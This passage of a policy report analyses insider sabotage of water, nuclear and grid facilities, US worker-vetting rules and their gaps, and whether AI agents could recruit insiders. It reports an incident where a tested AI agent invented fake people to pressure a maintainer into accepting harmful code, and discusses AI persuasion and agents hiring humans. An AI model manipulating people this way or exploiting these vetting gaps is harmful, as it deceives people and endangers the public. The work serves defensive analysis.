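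People like Wilkinson, who had his own reasons for wanting to attack that particular plant, seem to be rare. They are hard to count, though, because intelligence services and armed movements seldom publicise the insiders who turned them down. Someone with similar convictions but no organisation might act alone, as the former contractor at Maroochy Shire did over a private grievance. An outsider can supply weapons, a plan and encouragement, but has to find such a person on the staff or wait for one to appear.

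An AI could look for potential recruits in large numbers, and it wouldn't need a cause of its own, because a recruiter can appeal to a cause its audience already supports. ICCT describes Russian handlers who posted a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house they wanted burned. A frightened insider who has to stay committed for months needs much more support than someone recruited online for a single fire, or a worker on a platform where AI agents hire people for errands. Ismail kept Wilkinson committed by meeting him in person, sometimes over a bottle of whisky, and the ANC could offer Wilkinson refuge afterwards.

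Manual fallback makes the strangers even less useful. They could burn a relay cabinet or a cable outside the fence, but guards and spare parts can limit that damage. They couldn't operate the valves or pass unnoticed among a shift of people who know one another, but a colleague could. Wilkinson's fellow engineers held a farewell party for him on the afternoon he finished setting the bombs.

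## What one insider did to the Maroochy Shire sewage system

In early 2000 Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation of radio-controlled sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, repeatedly interfered with them by radio from his car. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. The harm was local, and the operators took weeks to realise that anyone was attacking the system. The case shows how much harm one knowledgeable person can do through a control system, which the volume view and the barrier view disagree about. It can't show how many people would accept a bribe, because no outsider recruited or paid Boden.

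### From a failed job application to an arrest

Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, had some 120,000 residents, 142 pumping stations and an average sewage flow of 35 million litres a day. A small computer at each station switched the pumps on and off, and used two-way radio to receive instructions from a control centre and send it alarms. Boden had been site supervisor on the project for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, for about two years, according to Abrams and Weiss's 2008 MITRE paper, *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. He resigned on 3 December 1999 and then asked the council for a job. The council told him to ask again later, and turned him down in January 2000.

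Abrams and Weiss think he wanted to get even with both organisations. A press report reposted by OODA Loop (2004), a security news site, describes a scheme to win paid work cleaning up the pollution he was causing. That is a weak source, but he could have had both motives, and neither required him to do as much damage as he could.

The faults began in late January, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the attack. Pumps stopped or ran continually for no apparent reason, stations lost contact with the control centre, and some alarms were false while others never arrived. Abrams and Weiss date the offences from 9 February and the acts Boden was convicted of from about 28 February, so nobody proved that he caused the earliest faults.

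On 16 March an investigator from Hunter Watertech traced false messages to a device posing as a pumping station. He blocked it for a while, but the intruder changed the device's identity and briefly shut him out of the network. The big spill came ten days later. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and then ran into a tidal canal. It also reached the grounds of a Hyatt hotel and killed marine life. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, gives the total as 800,000 litres, but Crawford writes of millions of litres in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*.

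On the evening of 23 April the intruder disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car around 10 pm and found a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech.

Accounts of the arrest differ. Abrams and Weiss first write that a policeman happened to stop the attacker for a traffic offence, but in their longer account he was already under surveillance. The second version fits better with what Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, told a conference. Crawford reports him saying that the utility had hired private investigators, who watched for the car from bridges and called the police. But Tripcony places this after an attack at 6.30 in the morning, so he may have confused two different days.

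Nobody had seen Boden interfere with the pumps, but the records on his laptop matched the utility's logs of its radio traffic. A jury convicted him on 30 counts, 27 of them for misusing a computer, two for stealing and one for causing serious environmental harm, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Queensland Judgments, an online record of the state's court decisions, lists a partly successful appeal in May 2002. The appeal court set aside six of the convictions and left the sentence alone. (Abrams and Weiss wrongly describe the appeal as rejected.)

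### Why nobody suspected sabotage at first

The control system was new, so the utility's staff blamed its faults on installation errors, poor software or interference from a neighbouring system. Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled everything and found it worked properly, but the faults continued. The system kept no log of the commands it received, so engineers could see simple messages such as "pump running" but not who had sent an instruction. Hunter Watertech added logging in early February.

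Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the sewage system, said the decisive clue was that settings kept changing in ways the system couldn't have caused by itself. Computerwoche, citing Tripcony, reports that at about 11 one night an engineer was adjusting the settings at some pumping stations and noticed that somebody was changing them back. This went on for half an hour.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, nearly two months passed between the first faults and the recognition that they were an attack. If Boden began only at the end of February, as his convictions imply, his interference was recognized in little more than two weeks. Some of the earlier faults may have been ordinary problems with a new system, which would have made his interference harder to spot.

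The environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the utility for the pollution while the utility was still looking for the culprit. To defend itself, the utility had to reveal that it suspected a hacker. A saboteur who makes an attack look like negligence can therefore turn the authorities against the victim, at least for a time.

### Missing controls and missed signs

Abrams and Weiss compared the case with the security controls that NIST recommended for federal computer systems in 2007. They found no cybersecurity policy at either organisation and no cyber defences on the system. The staff had no training in recognising an attack and no plan for responding to one. The radio network didn't check whether a command came from a legitimate device. Neither the utility nor the contractor seems to have noticed the missing equipment in time to act on it.

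Abrams and Weiss put most weight on Boden's position as an "insider who was never an employee of the organization he attacked." The council never hired him, so it could not have screened him as a new employee. Its contract with Hunter Watertech apparently didn't require background checks or procedures for staff who left. Abrams and Weiss recommend that such contracts treat a contractor's staff like the client's own. They also concede that someone as determined and knowledgeable as Boden might have defeated the controls they list.

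Idaho National Laboratory identified 94 signs of the attack that people could have noticed. Sixteen came before the investigation started, and only three of those seemed likely to catch anyone's attention. The early signs included the missing equipment and Boden's car near the utility's sites. If logging had been in place from the start, staff might also have seen radio traffic that made no sense.

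This is a helpful checklist, but hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Boden had worked at those sites for two years, and a colleague who saw his car in February would have had little reason to report it. The missing equipment is a more realistic warning, because a contractor can count its radios and computers whenever a supervisor leaves. The log is better still, because it would have worked no matter who was sending the commands. It also later helped to convict Boden.

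### A former employee's login in Kansas

The Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas serves about 1,500 customers. It hired Wyatt Travnichek in January 2018, and his duties included monitoring the treatment plant after hours through a remote login. He resigned a year later. On 27 March 2019, someone used that login to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (2021). Investigators traced the login to Travnichek's phone, which he had with him that night.

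The district's staff shared a pass code, and nobody had changed it when Travnichek left. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Kansas case, it is unlikely that anyone would have flagged the login as suspicious, since several people could legitimately have used the same account. Travnichek needed a phone and a code he already knew, not the stolen equipment and expert knowledge that Boden's attack required.

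A customer service specialist at the district said the shutdown had no effect on drinking water. An FBI official said Travnichek had "directly placed the public in harm's way", which describes the risk better than the result. The U.S. Department of Justice had announced an indictment alleging that he meant to harm the district. He told investigators he had been drunk and remembered nothing, and he pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and reckless damage to a computer. Associated Press' *Former Kansas rural water system employee pleads guilty to shutting system down* (2021) reports that the plea agreement called for a year in jail.

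Three more American cases resemble these two, and prosecutors announced no outside recruiter in any of them:

- Rambler Gallo maintained the control computers at the water treatment plant in Discovery Bay, California, which serves 15,000 people. While still employed by a contractor there, he set up his own remote access, according to Local News Matters' *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced* (2024). He resigned, and in January 2021 he used it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* alleges that he removed the plant's main monitoring software and switched off its servers.
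- Adam Flanagan, a radio engineer, lost his job at a company that made remote water-meter readers. He then disabled readers belonging to several water utilities, which had to send staff to read the meters by hand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bala Cynwyd man sentenced to prison for hacking water utilities* (2017).
- Robert Bullock, a water worker in Stoughton, Massachusetts, tampered with the town's supply in person. He went into a pumping station one evening in November 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Pleads Guilty to Tampering with Drinking Water*.

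Some of the penalties were light. Gallo got six months of home confinement, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack on East Bay water treatment*. Prosecutors asked for a year and a day for Bullock, but the judge gave him time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water*. Allan Liska argues that the penalty far outweighs any bribe, but this assumes that courts punish insiders heavily, which they didn't always do here. A judge would probably be harsher with someone who sabotaged a water supply for money.

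### What kept the damage local

The Maroochy spill was disgusting and expensive, but its 800,000 litres were only about 33 minutes' worth of the system's normal flow of 35 million litres a day. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, cleaning and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. The utility also spent at least A$75,000 on new locks for the pumping stations. The clean-up took days, but the number of faults didn't return to normal until October, about six months after the arrest.

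Maroochy gives little support to the barrier view because it had hardly any barriers. The damage stayed local mostly because the system moved sewage through many separate stations, and a stopped pump usually leaves some time before anything overflows. Operators don't have that time with the overheating chemical reactor in Marszal's example, so engineers have to build in a limit on the damage. Wyman, in a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, similarly argues that attacks on control systems start in the computers but do their worst harm physically, so physical protections can greatly reduce the risk.

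Staff working by hand also helped, though it is hard to say how much. When the control centre lost control of the pumps, the utility sent technicians to correct the faults and run the affected stations manually. Idaho National Laboratory calls this "an insufficient workaround", because the March overflow happened anyway. But Boden drove out on at least 46 occasions, and the court evidence that Abrams and Weiss summarise mentions only one overflow. The technicians probably prevented others, though Boden may also have held back or failed to do what he wanted.

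Maroochy was also not a fair test of manual fallback. Boden was still disabling alarms by radio in late April, so at least some stations must still have been accepting his commands. He could not have reached a station that staff had disconnected from the network, and disconnection would also have put Travnichek's and Gallo's targets out of their reach. Of the five men, only Bullock did something that would still threaten a plant under manual control.

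### If the insider still worked there, or had expert help

Boden would have been much harder to catch if he had kept his job as Hunter Watertech's site supervisor. When the council called in the company to find the cause of the faults, he would have been an obvious person to ask, and he could have blamed the software for months. The radio and computer in his car were incriminating partly because he no longer had a work reason to carry them. An employee could have said he was driving to a repair.

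A current employee would have more to lose, and the employer would know where he was supposed to be. But he would also be among the people sent to run the pumps by hand, and then he wouldn't need the control system, just as Wilkinson didn't at Koeberg and the saboteur didn't at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear reactor in 2014. The barrier view depends on colleagues noticing, but pumping stations are normally unstaffed, so nobody watches a technician sent to one alone. To apply a two-person rule during an emergency, a utility would have to send technicians out in pairs, which would halve the number of stations it could cover, a serious drawback when there are 142 of them.

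Witnesses at Boden's trial said that the intruder knew the system in more detail than even the council's own technical staff were likely to. Most employees therefore couldn't have done what he did without help. An outside engineer or a capable AI could supply much of the missing skill, so a recruiter might need only an ordinary technician instead of someone like Boden. The outsider would still depend on the technician for facts about the particular site, as Fahd depended on AT&T's staff to explain the new unlocking system.

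Help could also make an attack bigger. Boden worked alone from one car, and the technicians still couldn't keep up. Interference with many stations at once would stretch them further, and a small utility might have to ask its neighbours for staff. One recruit is therefore probably enough to cause a local emergency at a water system. None of these cases shows one person causing a severe and lasting emergency, but they don't rule it out, because they involve only five people, who mostly acted on their own and some of whom had modest aims.

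The best defences against an assisted insider are mostly those Maroochy lacked in 2000. Mechanical safeguards and equipment that rejects commands from unknown devices work however clever the sender is. But an employee may have a legitimate device and the key to the building. Against that person, a utility has to rely on separate approval for dangerous actions, the presence of other people, and its judgement of whom to let in.

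## Vetting and reliability rules for nuclear, power and chemical workers

How strictly a US facility must vet its workers depends mostly on its industry. A nuclear plant must investigate everyone with unescorted access and keep monitoring them afterwards, though in 2026 the nuclear regulator proposed relaxing several of its checks. An electricity company must check criminal records every seven years, but only for people with access to its more important control systems. Chemical plants had a federal screening rule until Congress let it expire in 2023, and no general federal rule requires water utilities or phone companies to vet their staff. All these checks are better at finding people with a troubled past than people who might later take a bribe.

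### Getting unescorted access to a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear power plants. After the attacks of September 2001, it reviewed its security rules and ordered plants to control more tightly who came in and where they went. Its access authorization rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR), covers anyone with unescorted access to the protected area (the fenced and guarded zone) or the vital areas (which contain the most important safety equipment). The rule also covers people who could affect safety by computer, including from off site, and applies equally to contractors' staff and the plant's own.

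Before granting access, the plant confirms the applicant's identity and asks employers about the past three years. It reviews the applicant's full credit history and entire criminal record, and contacts references who aren't close relatives. Every applicant takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist then interviews those whose results raise concerns and everyone applying for a job critical to safety or security. Someone whom one plant has turned away may not enter any plant, even under escort, until they have passed the whole process. Checks like these might well have stopped Rodney Wilkinson, the army deserter who bombed Koeberg.

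Nuclear plants must repeat workers' criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For guards, reactor operators, network administrators and some others, they must repeat these checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five. At least every 31 days, managers must review the list of people allowed into each vital area and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

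A separate set of regulations, Part 26, covers fitness for duty. Plants test people for drugs and alcohol before granting access and at random afterwards, limit working hours so that staff don't become dangerously tired, and offer confidential counselling. These rules exist mainly to prevent accidents, but they have some bearing on bribery because an addiction is expensive and a worker hiding one is easier to blackmail.

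### Colleagues as the continuing check

Everyone with access must learn to recognise worrying behaviour in others, pass an exam on it and take a refresher about once a year. They must report concerns to a manager or to the official who decides on access. That official reassesses the person and suspends their access if there is reason to doubt them. Supervisors also review each worker once a year. Workers must promptly report their own arrests and criminal charges, but not speeding tickets.

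The access authorization rule does not expressly require anyone to report an offer from an outsider. Its requirements to report arrests and concerns about colleagues don't cover a worker who turns down $50,000 from a stranger. A plant's own procedures may well require such reports. The plant must also tell the authorities about suspicious activity, but it can report an offer only if it learns of it.

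This gap would be easy to close. Companies that hold classified US government information already have to report attempts to compromise a cleared employee. But a formal duty wouldn't get every approach reported. In MITRE's training study, people who worked in national security reported fewer than a third of the suspicious messages after reading the usual slides.

The nuclear rule also makes it risky for workers to report personal problems. When a worker reports an arrest, the official has to reconsider that worker's access the same day. Someone who has gambling debts or is being blackmailed could reasonably expect similar treatment, and may decide to keep quiet. NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a guide for plants, mentions extortion as a possible motive and tries to address this problem. It asks counselling staff to tell security about anyone who might harm themselves or others,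 but without giving the impression that asking for help will be held against people. This is hard to do because, in some cases, workers who ask for help would lose their access.

### The insider mitigation programme and the two-person rule

Another regulation, paragraph 73.55(b)(9) in the eCFR, requires each nuclear plant to combine its access checks, fitness-for-duty rules, cybersecurity and physical protection into an insider mitigation programme. The programme must monitor whether people remain trustworthy and limit what they could do if they aren't. Its stated aim is to prevent an insider from undermining the plant's protection against serious damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

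According to the NRC guide, armed officers should make random patrols of the equipment that a saboteur would have to disable to cause a serious accident. Control room staff can't always tell from their screens that somebody has tampered with a device, so operators should look for tampering on their rounds. A plant can replace some patrols with cameras and sensors that detect tampering, and an alert should reach at least two members of the response force so that one corrupt guard can't suppress it.

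In 1983, the NRC warned the industry about deliberate acts against plant equipment that operators had not been prepared to assess. It issued a second notice, on tampering and vandalism, in 1996.

The IAEA recommends a two-person rule for some nuclear work. This would go further than the access authorization rule and the NRC's list of minimum elements for an insider mitigation programme, neither of which includes it. The obvious objection is the cost of extra staff.

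Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders will never conspire. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in a political assassination, which shows that pairing people can fail when both share a cause. Two workers willing to commit sabotage for money, and to risk telling each other so, would presumably be harder to find.

A cheaper approach is to identify the jobs in which one insider could cause serious harm. An older NRC regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, covered certain sites that held special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and some kinds of uranium. It required operators to list every job in which someone could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage alone, with a helper who had no clearance, or by ordering or coercing others. A waterworks or grid company could draw up a similar list in a few days and apply its two-person rule only to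 those jobs.

### The power grid

Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid must follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and in the United States they can be fined for breaking them. The seventh version of the standard on staff, CIP-004, took effect in January 2024. It requires a personnel risk assessment, a limited check in which the company confirms the person's identity and searches for criminal records from the past seven years. The search covers where the person lives now and anywhere else they lived for six months or more during that time. The company must repeat the assessment at least every seven years.

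Each company decides what sort of record would disqualify someone. CIP-004 doesn't require credit checks, psychological tests or monitoring by colleagues. Staff get security reminders every quarter and training at least every 15 months. The standard is stricter about people who leave, whose physical and remote access the company must cut off within 24 hours. A similar rule for water utilities might have prevented the shutdown in Kansas, where Wyatt Travnichek's old login still worked two months after he resigned.

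Many grid workers fall outside the assessment. NERC sorts control systems by how much harm their loss could do. The assessment applies to people with access to high-impact systems, such as those in the largest control centres. It also applies to people with access to medium-impact systems, but only those reachable over an outside network. It doesn't apply to workers at the many low-impact sites, and NERC's standards mostly don't cover the local lines that carry power to homes.

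The exemption for systems without an outside connection makes sense for hacking, because hackers can't easily reach them, but the same isolation gives attackers a reason to recruit insiders. If a substation's computers are cut off from the outside world, an attacker would need somebody with a key.

CIP-004 also lets companies waive prior training and the normal authorisation process in certain emergencies. The nuclear rule's list of people allowed into vital areas likewise applies only in non-emergency conditions. These exceptions are understandable because a utility recovering from a storm needs to borrow qualified workers. But a facility in manual fallback is probably in an emergency too, so some of the controls on who comes in can loosen when the facility most depends on the people inside.

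### Chemicals, water and telecoms

CISA ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which applied to plants that held dangerous amounts of chemicals such as chlorine or explosives ingredients. The programme's personnel surety standard required plants to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of anyone with unescorted access to restricted areas or critical equipment. Plants also had to check these people for terrorist ties, usually by sending their names to CISA for comparison with the federal watchlist.

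Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. CISA could no longer enforce the standard or screen names under it. A plant could still pay for ordinary criminal checks, but it could not search the watchlist itself. Some chemical plants at ports still had to follow separate rules on port workers.

The watchlist check would have done little against bribery, because it flags people already suspected of terrorism, and a technician who takes money from a stranger would very rarely be one of them. Losing the criminal check matters more, though many large chemical companies would presumably run one even if it weren't required.

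Public water systems were exempt from CFATS even while it was in force. Since 2018, federal law has required systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including deliberate attacks, and to update the assessment every five years, but it doesn't require them to vet workers. States license treatment plant operators, but mainly test whether they can do the job. Utilities, or their state or city, therefore mostly decide whether to check applicants' backgrounds.

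Phone companies have about the same freedom in vetting staff. Some foreign-owned carriers agree to screen staff as a condition of their federal licences, and companies with classified contracts need cleared employees. But no general rule requires screening for the shop managers and call-centre workers whom criminals have bribed. The FCC's delayed rule on SIM swaps wouldn't require background checks either.

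| | First checks | Repeat checks | Observation of staff | Express duty on staff to report an approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Identity, employment, credit, references, criminal record, psychological test, drugs and alcohol | Criminal and credit checks every five years, or three for critical jobs; random drug and alcohol tests | Required, with yearly training and a supervisor's review | No |
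| US grid, under CIP-004 | Identity and seven years of criminal records | Every seven years | Not required | No |
| US chemical plants, under CFATS until July 2023 | Identity, criminal record, right to work, terrorist ties | No fixed interval for criminal records | Not required | No |
| US water utilities | No general federal requirement | None | Not required | No |
| US phone companies | No general federal requirement | None | Not required | No |
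| IAEA guidance for nuclear operators (not binding) | Identity, work history, trustworthiness, debts, grievances, addictions | During employment, more often for people with the most access | Recommended | No, but employers should encourage staff to report intimidation |

Of the rules and guidance covered here, only the IAEA's advice directly addresses what an employee should do after a threat, and it is not binding on operators. The NRC consulted it when revising the 2022 guide.

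### What a background check can't see

Background checks are designed to find past trouble, such as Wilkinson's desertion. They work badly on people whose trouble starts after the check, or who have no trouble and just find the offer attractive.

Recruiters can also move much faster than any schedule of repeat checks. Jonathan Katz, the phone shop manager in New Jersey, made his first illegal SIM swap about a day after a buyer contacted him. If a worker falls into debt at a random moment, the average wait until the next check is two and a half years at a nuclear plant with five-year checks. The average wait is three and a half years on the grid, where the criminal records search wouldn't find the debt anyway.

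Only about a quarter of the saboteurs in ICCT's European study had a criminal record, so the grid's check would have missed the rest. Most of these saboteurs weren't insiders, and people who already work at a utility are probably even less likely to have a record.

Vetting almost certainly failed at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear reactor, although nobody knows how. On 5 August 2014 someone there deliberately drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine, which overheated and was wrecked. The reactor shut down automatically and released no radiation, but it produced no electricity until December. Cracks had already forced two other Belgian reactors to close before the sabotage. The damage cost more than $100 million.

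Investigators found no sign of a break-in and concluded that an insider was responsible, but they have never publicly identified the person. Workers at Doel needed security clearance, so the saboteur had very likely passed the checks. The motive is also unknown, so Doel 4 can't be counted as a case of bribery or as evidence against it. It does show that an insider at a vetted site can do very expensive damage without being identified. A recruiter could point to this when making an offer, since Allan Liska's explanation for why employees refuse depends on their expecting to be caught.

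Doel also had a clear example of a worker who changed after passing a security screening. A contractor's technician was cleared in 2009 and worked on the same reactor until 2012, when he left to fight in Syria. Nobody has shown that he was connected to the sabotage.

The operator later added cameras and required people to work in pairs in some areas. Both measures would work just as well against a saboteur with a clean record.

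Colleagues are supposed to notice and report workers who change. Bunn and Sagan doubt that they do so reliably, because people who notice a warning sign often explain it away or leave it to somebody else. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues and superiors had noticed his increasingly extreme views, but the army promoted him anyway. A worker who has accepted a bribe would probably show far fewer warning signs than Hasan did.

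Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected serious failures, so their cases can't give a failure rate. When vetting works, a plant turns down an applicant who might have caused trouble years later, and nobody learns whether they would have. To measure the effect of vetting, researchers would have to compare similar facilities with and without it and count insider attacks, which are rarer than almost any other workplace crime.

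### What drug tests reveal about screening

Drug testing gives a rough idea of how people respond to a check they know is coming. NRC (2026), a proposal to revise the security rules, reports that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations at nuclear sites each year are attempts to cheat the test, usually by handing in a sample that isn't the person's own, such as synthetic urine. This includes only detected attempts. Contractors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees.

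Laboratory tests are among the most objective parts of the system, yet a substantial share of the people they catch have tried to cheat on them. Interviews and questionnaires are presumably easier to cheat on because they depend on candid answers. The figures also support the concern about contractors raised by the Maroochy Shire case, although drug use is a poor indicator of who would take a bribe.

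Random testing also misses many people in any given year. A plant must currently carry out half as many tests a year as it has workers. Because the choice is random, some people are picked twice and others not at all. If the plant picks people independently throughout the year, about 61 percent of workers will go untested. The NRC has proposed halving the rate for most plant employees, which would raise that share to about 78 percent. Reactor operators, security officers and certain supervisors would stay at the present rate.

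The same proposal would also strengthen the tests by letting plants use saliva in all cases, instead of only when they suspect cheating. A tester can watch someone give a saliva sample, which makes it much harder to substitute another person's.

### One layer among several

Regulators never expected vetting to work alone, which answers much of this criticism. In its guide, the NRC treats insiders as highly unpredictable and asks plants to address both their intentions and their ability to do harm. Someone who passes the background check still faces supervisors, random drug tests, patrols and controls on vital areas. The IAEA takes a similar view.

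This is largely right, so the failure of one check doesn't mean the whole system is inadequate. But the layers are less independent than they look. Behavioural observation, the supervisor's review and the reporting of tampering all rely on employees being willing to get someone they know into trouble. At Koeberg, Wilkinson's friendship with the chief guard seems to have helped him get away with breaking the rules. Friendship doesn't affect cameras, tamper alarms and mechanical safeguards, so they add more protection than another form for the supervisor to fill in.

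The NRC's 2026 proposal would remove parts of some layers of vetting on the ground that others remain. It would end repeat credit checks, although plants would still review an applicant's credit at the start. Supervisors who see a worker often enough to judge them would no longer have to do the annual review. Plants would audit their own access programmes every three years instead of every two, and contractors' programmes every two years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers guards, fuel storage and much else, would save the industry and the agency $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The NRC says it aims to remove duplicative and outdated requirements while keeping its oversight.

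The credit check is the most questionable of these cuts. The NRC argues that repeating it has added little in practice, and that criminal checks and observation are better at revealing problems. That may be true of problems in general, but a credit report can show that somebody badly needs money before they have done anything wrong, whereas a criminal record appears only afterwards, if at all. Colleagues may not know about a debt that somebody is ashamed of. In the Buffalo studies, need changed students' answers far more than salary did. Most people in debt never betray their employer, so a bad credit report would be a good reason to offer help but not to dismiss anyone.

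Plants could also join a federal service that automatically tells them about new arrests. They would learn of an arrest soon after it happened, instead of waiting up to five years or relying on the worker to report it, and they could do fewer repeat criminal checks.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the NRC's staff also want to retire eight of the 11 routine security inspection procedures, including those on access authorization and fitness for duty, and move the most important parts into two new ones. Each of these changes might be harmless alone, but the NRC justifies cutting one check by pointing to others, such as audits and inspections, that it is also cutting. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* supports much of the wider overhaul but urges the agency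 to ensure that the new rules "work as a coherent system".

The comment period on the security proposal closed on 27 July 2026. Three months later, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the president's order to speed up licensing. The existing security rules were therefore still in force.

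The proposal would also relax vetting at plants whose design makes a large release of radiation practically impossible, even if nobody on site acts to prevent it. These plants could use the lighter access authorization rules that the NRC wrote for some new reactors, set out in eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. They wouldn't have to give anyone a psychological assessment, and could reduce their training on colleagues' behaviour to general advice to report anything odd. This is quite consistent with the barrier view, because an insider who can't cause a disaster doesn't need such close watching.

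The NRC's job is to protect the public from radiation, so it bases its rules on that danger. For the same reason, it plans to let new plants start full access authorization just before they load fuel into the reactor, instead of before the fuel arrives on site. But a saboteur may only want to stop a plant from producing power. Koeberg's reactors had no fuel in them when Wilkinson's bombs went off, and Doel 4 released no radiation, yet both attacks kept a large power station off the grid for months.

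## Whether an AI can do the recruiting

AI systems can already find people online, argue with them persuasively and pay them for small jobs, but no published case up to December 2026 shows one recruiting an employee to sabotage their own workplace. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the closest real incident. In July 2026 an AI agent the institute was testing invented several people online and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

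An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as browsing websites and sending messages, with little human supervision. To recruit an insider, an agent would have to find a suitable person, persuade them, pay them and keep them committed until the job was done. The evidence is strongest on persuasion, though nearly all of it concerns harmless acts, and weakest on keeping a recruit committed.

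### Finding people

Collecting the names of possible recruits is easy. The man behind the DemonWare emails found names on LinkedIn, and the agent in AISI's test looked up the project's maintainers before trying to influence one. Working out which employees would accept an offer is much harder. Psychologists can't predict this, and nobody has shown that an AI can.

An agent can also post a job and let people apply. RentAHuman, the website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. On 20 February Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings then visible. Ninety-nine of them (32.7 percent) had come through channels meant for software rather than through the ordinary web page.

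That doesn't prove that AI agents were acting on their own, because a person can write a script that posts jobs, or approve each job that an agent drafts. Some accounts did look automated. The busiest one in the software channels posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But a human fraudster's script would leave the same signs. The 32.7 percent could also be too low, because an agent can use the web page.

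Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
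| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

The paper's summary says that all this was on sale for a median of $25 per worker. In fact $25 is the median for the whole site, and four of the six kinds of abuse cost less. The count of abusive listings is also uncertain. The table adds up to 35, but when Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, they counted 51 abusive listings that the rules caught, with one false alarm. The site apparently did no such screening. (They wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.)

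Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 97.4 percent of the listings were filled or partly filled, which contradicts their own data. More than half of the listings were still open, and one of their tables shows that requesters had filled only 0.8 percent of the places on offer. The 97.4 percent seems to come from dividing 295 filled places by 303 listings, although some listings were for hundreds of workers. Dividing 295 by the 12,049 places gives 2.4 percent, which doesn't match the table either. Whether the right figure is 0.8 or 2.4 percent, very few people had got a job.

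Even jobs that looked suspicious drew many applications, including 79 for the listing about login codes and 72 for one of the impersonation jobs. Applying is free, and some applicants may not have understood the job. Applicants also couldn't tell whether an AI was hiring them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026. Some of them, like JURIST's writer, were only curious. If three in 1,000 worked for a utility, that would be about 2,300 people scattered around the world. That might be useful to a recruiter who would accept any facility, but one who wanted a particular waterworks would still have to write to its staff.

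Agents have had more trouble with ordinary freelance sites. Brown, of Upwork, told CDO Magazine that agents trying to post jobs there were "not very good at it today" and couldn't do tasks such as creating accounts. That is probably out of date, since the agent in AISI's test created and used several fake accounts.

### Persuading them

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics,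 and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI recruiter posing as a person would probably need the same limits, because a 300-word answer within a second would give it away. But an AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once, and be as persuasive as a champion debater in each, would still be a far better recruiter than any gang.

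AI can also persuade people to give small sums. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also reports that language models outperformed humans in donation appeals, but it distinguishes a small gift from acts that require substantial personal sacrifice.

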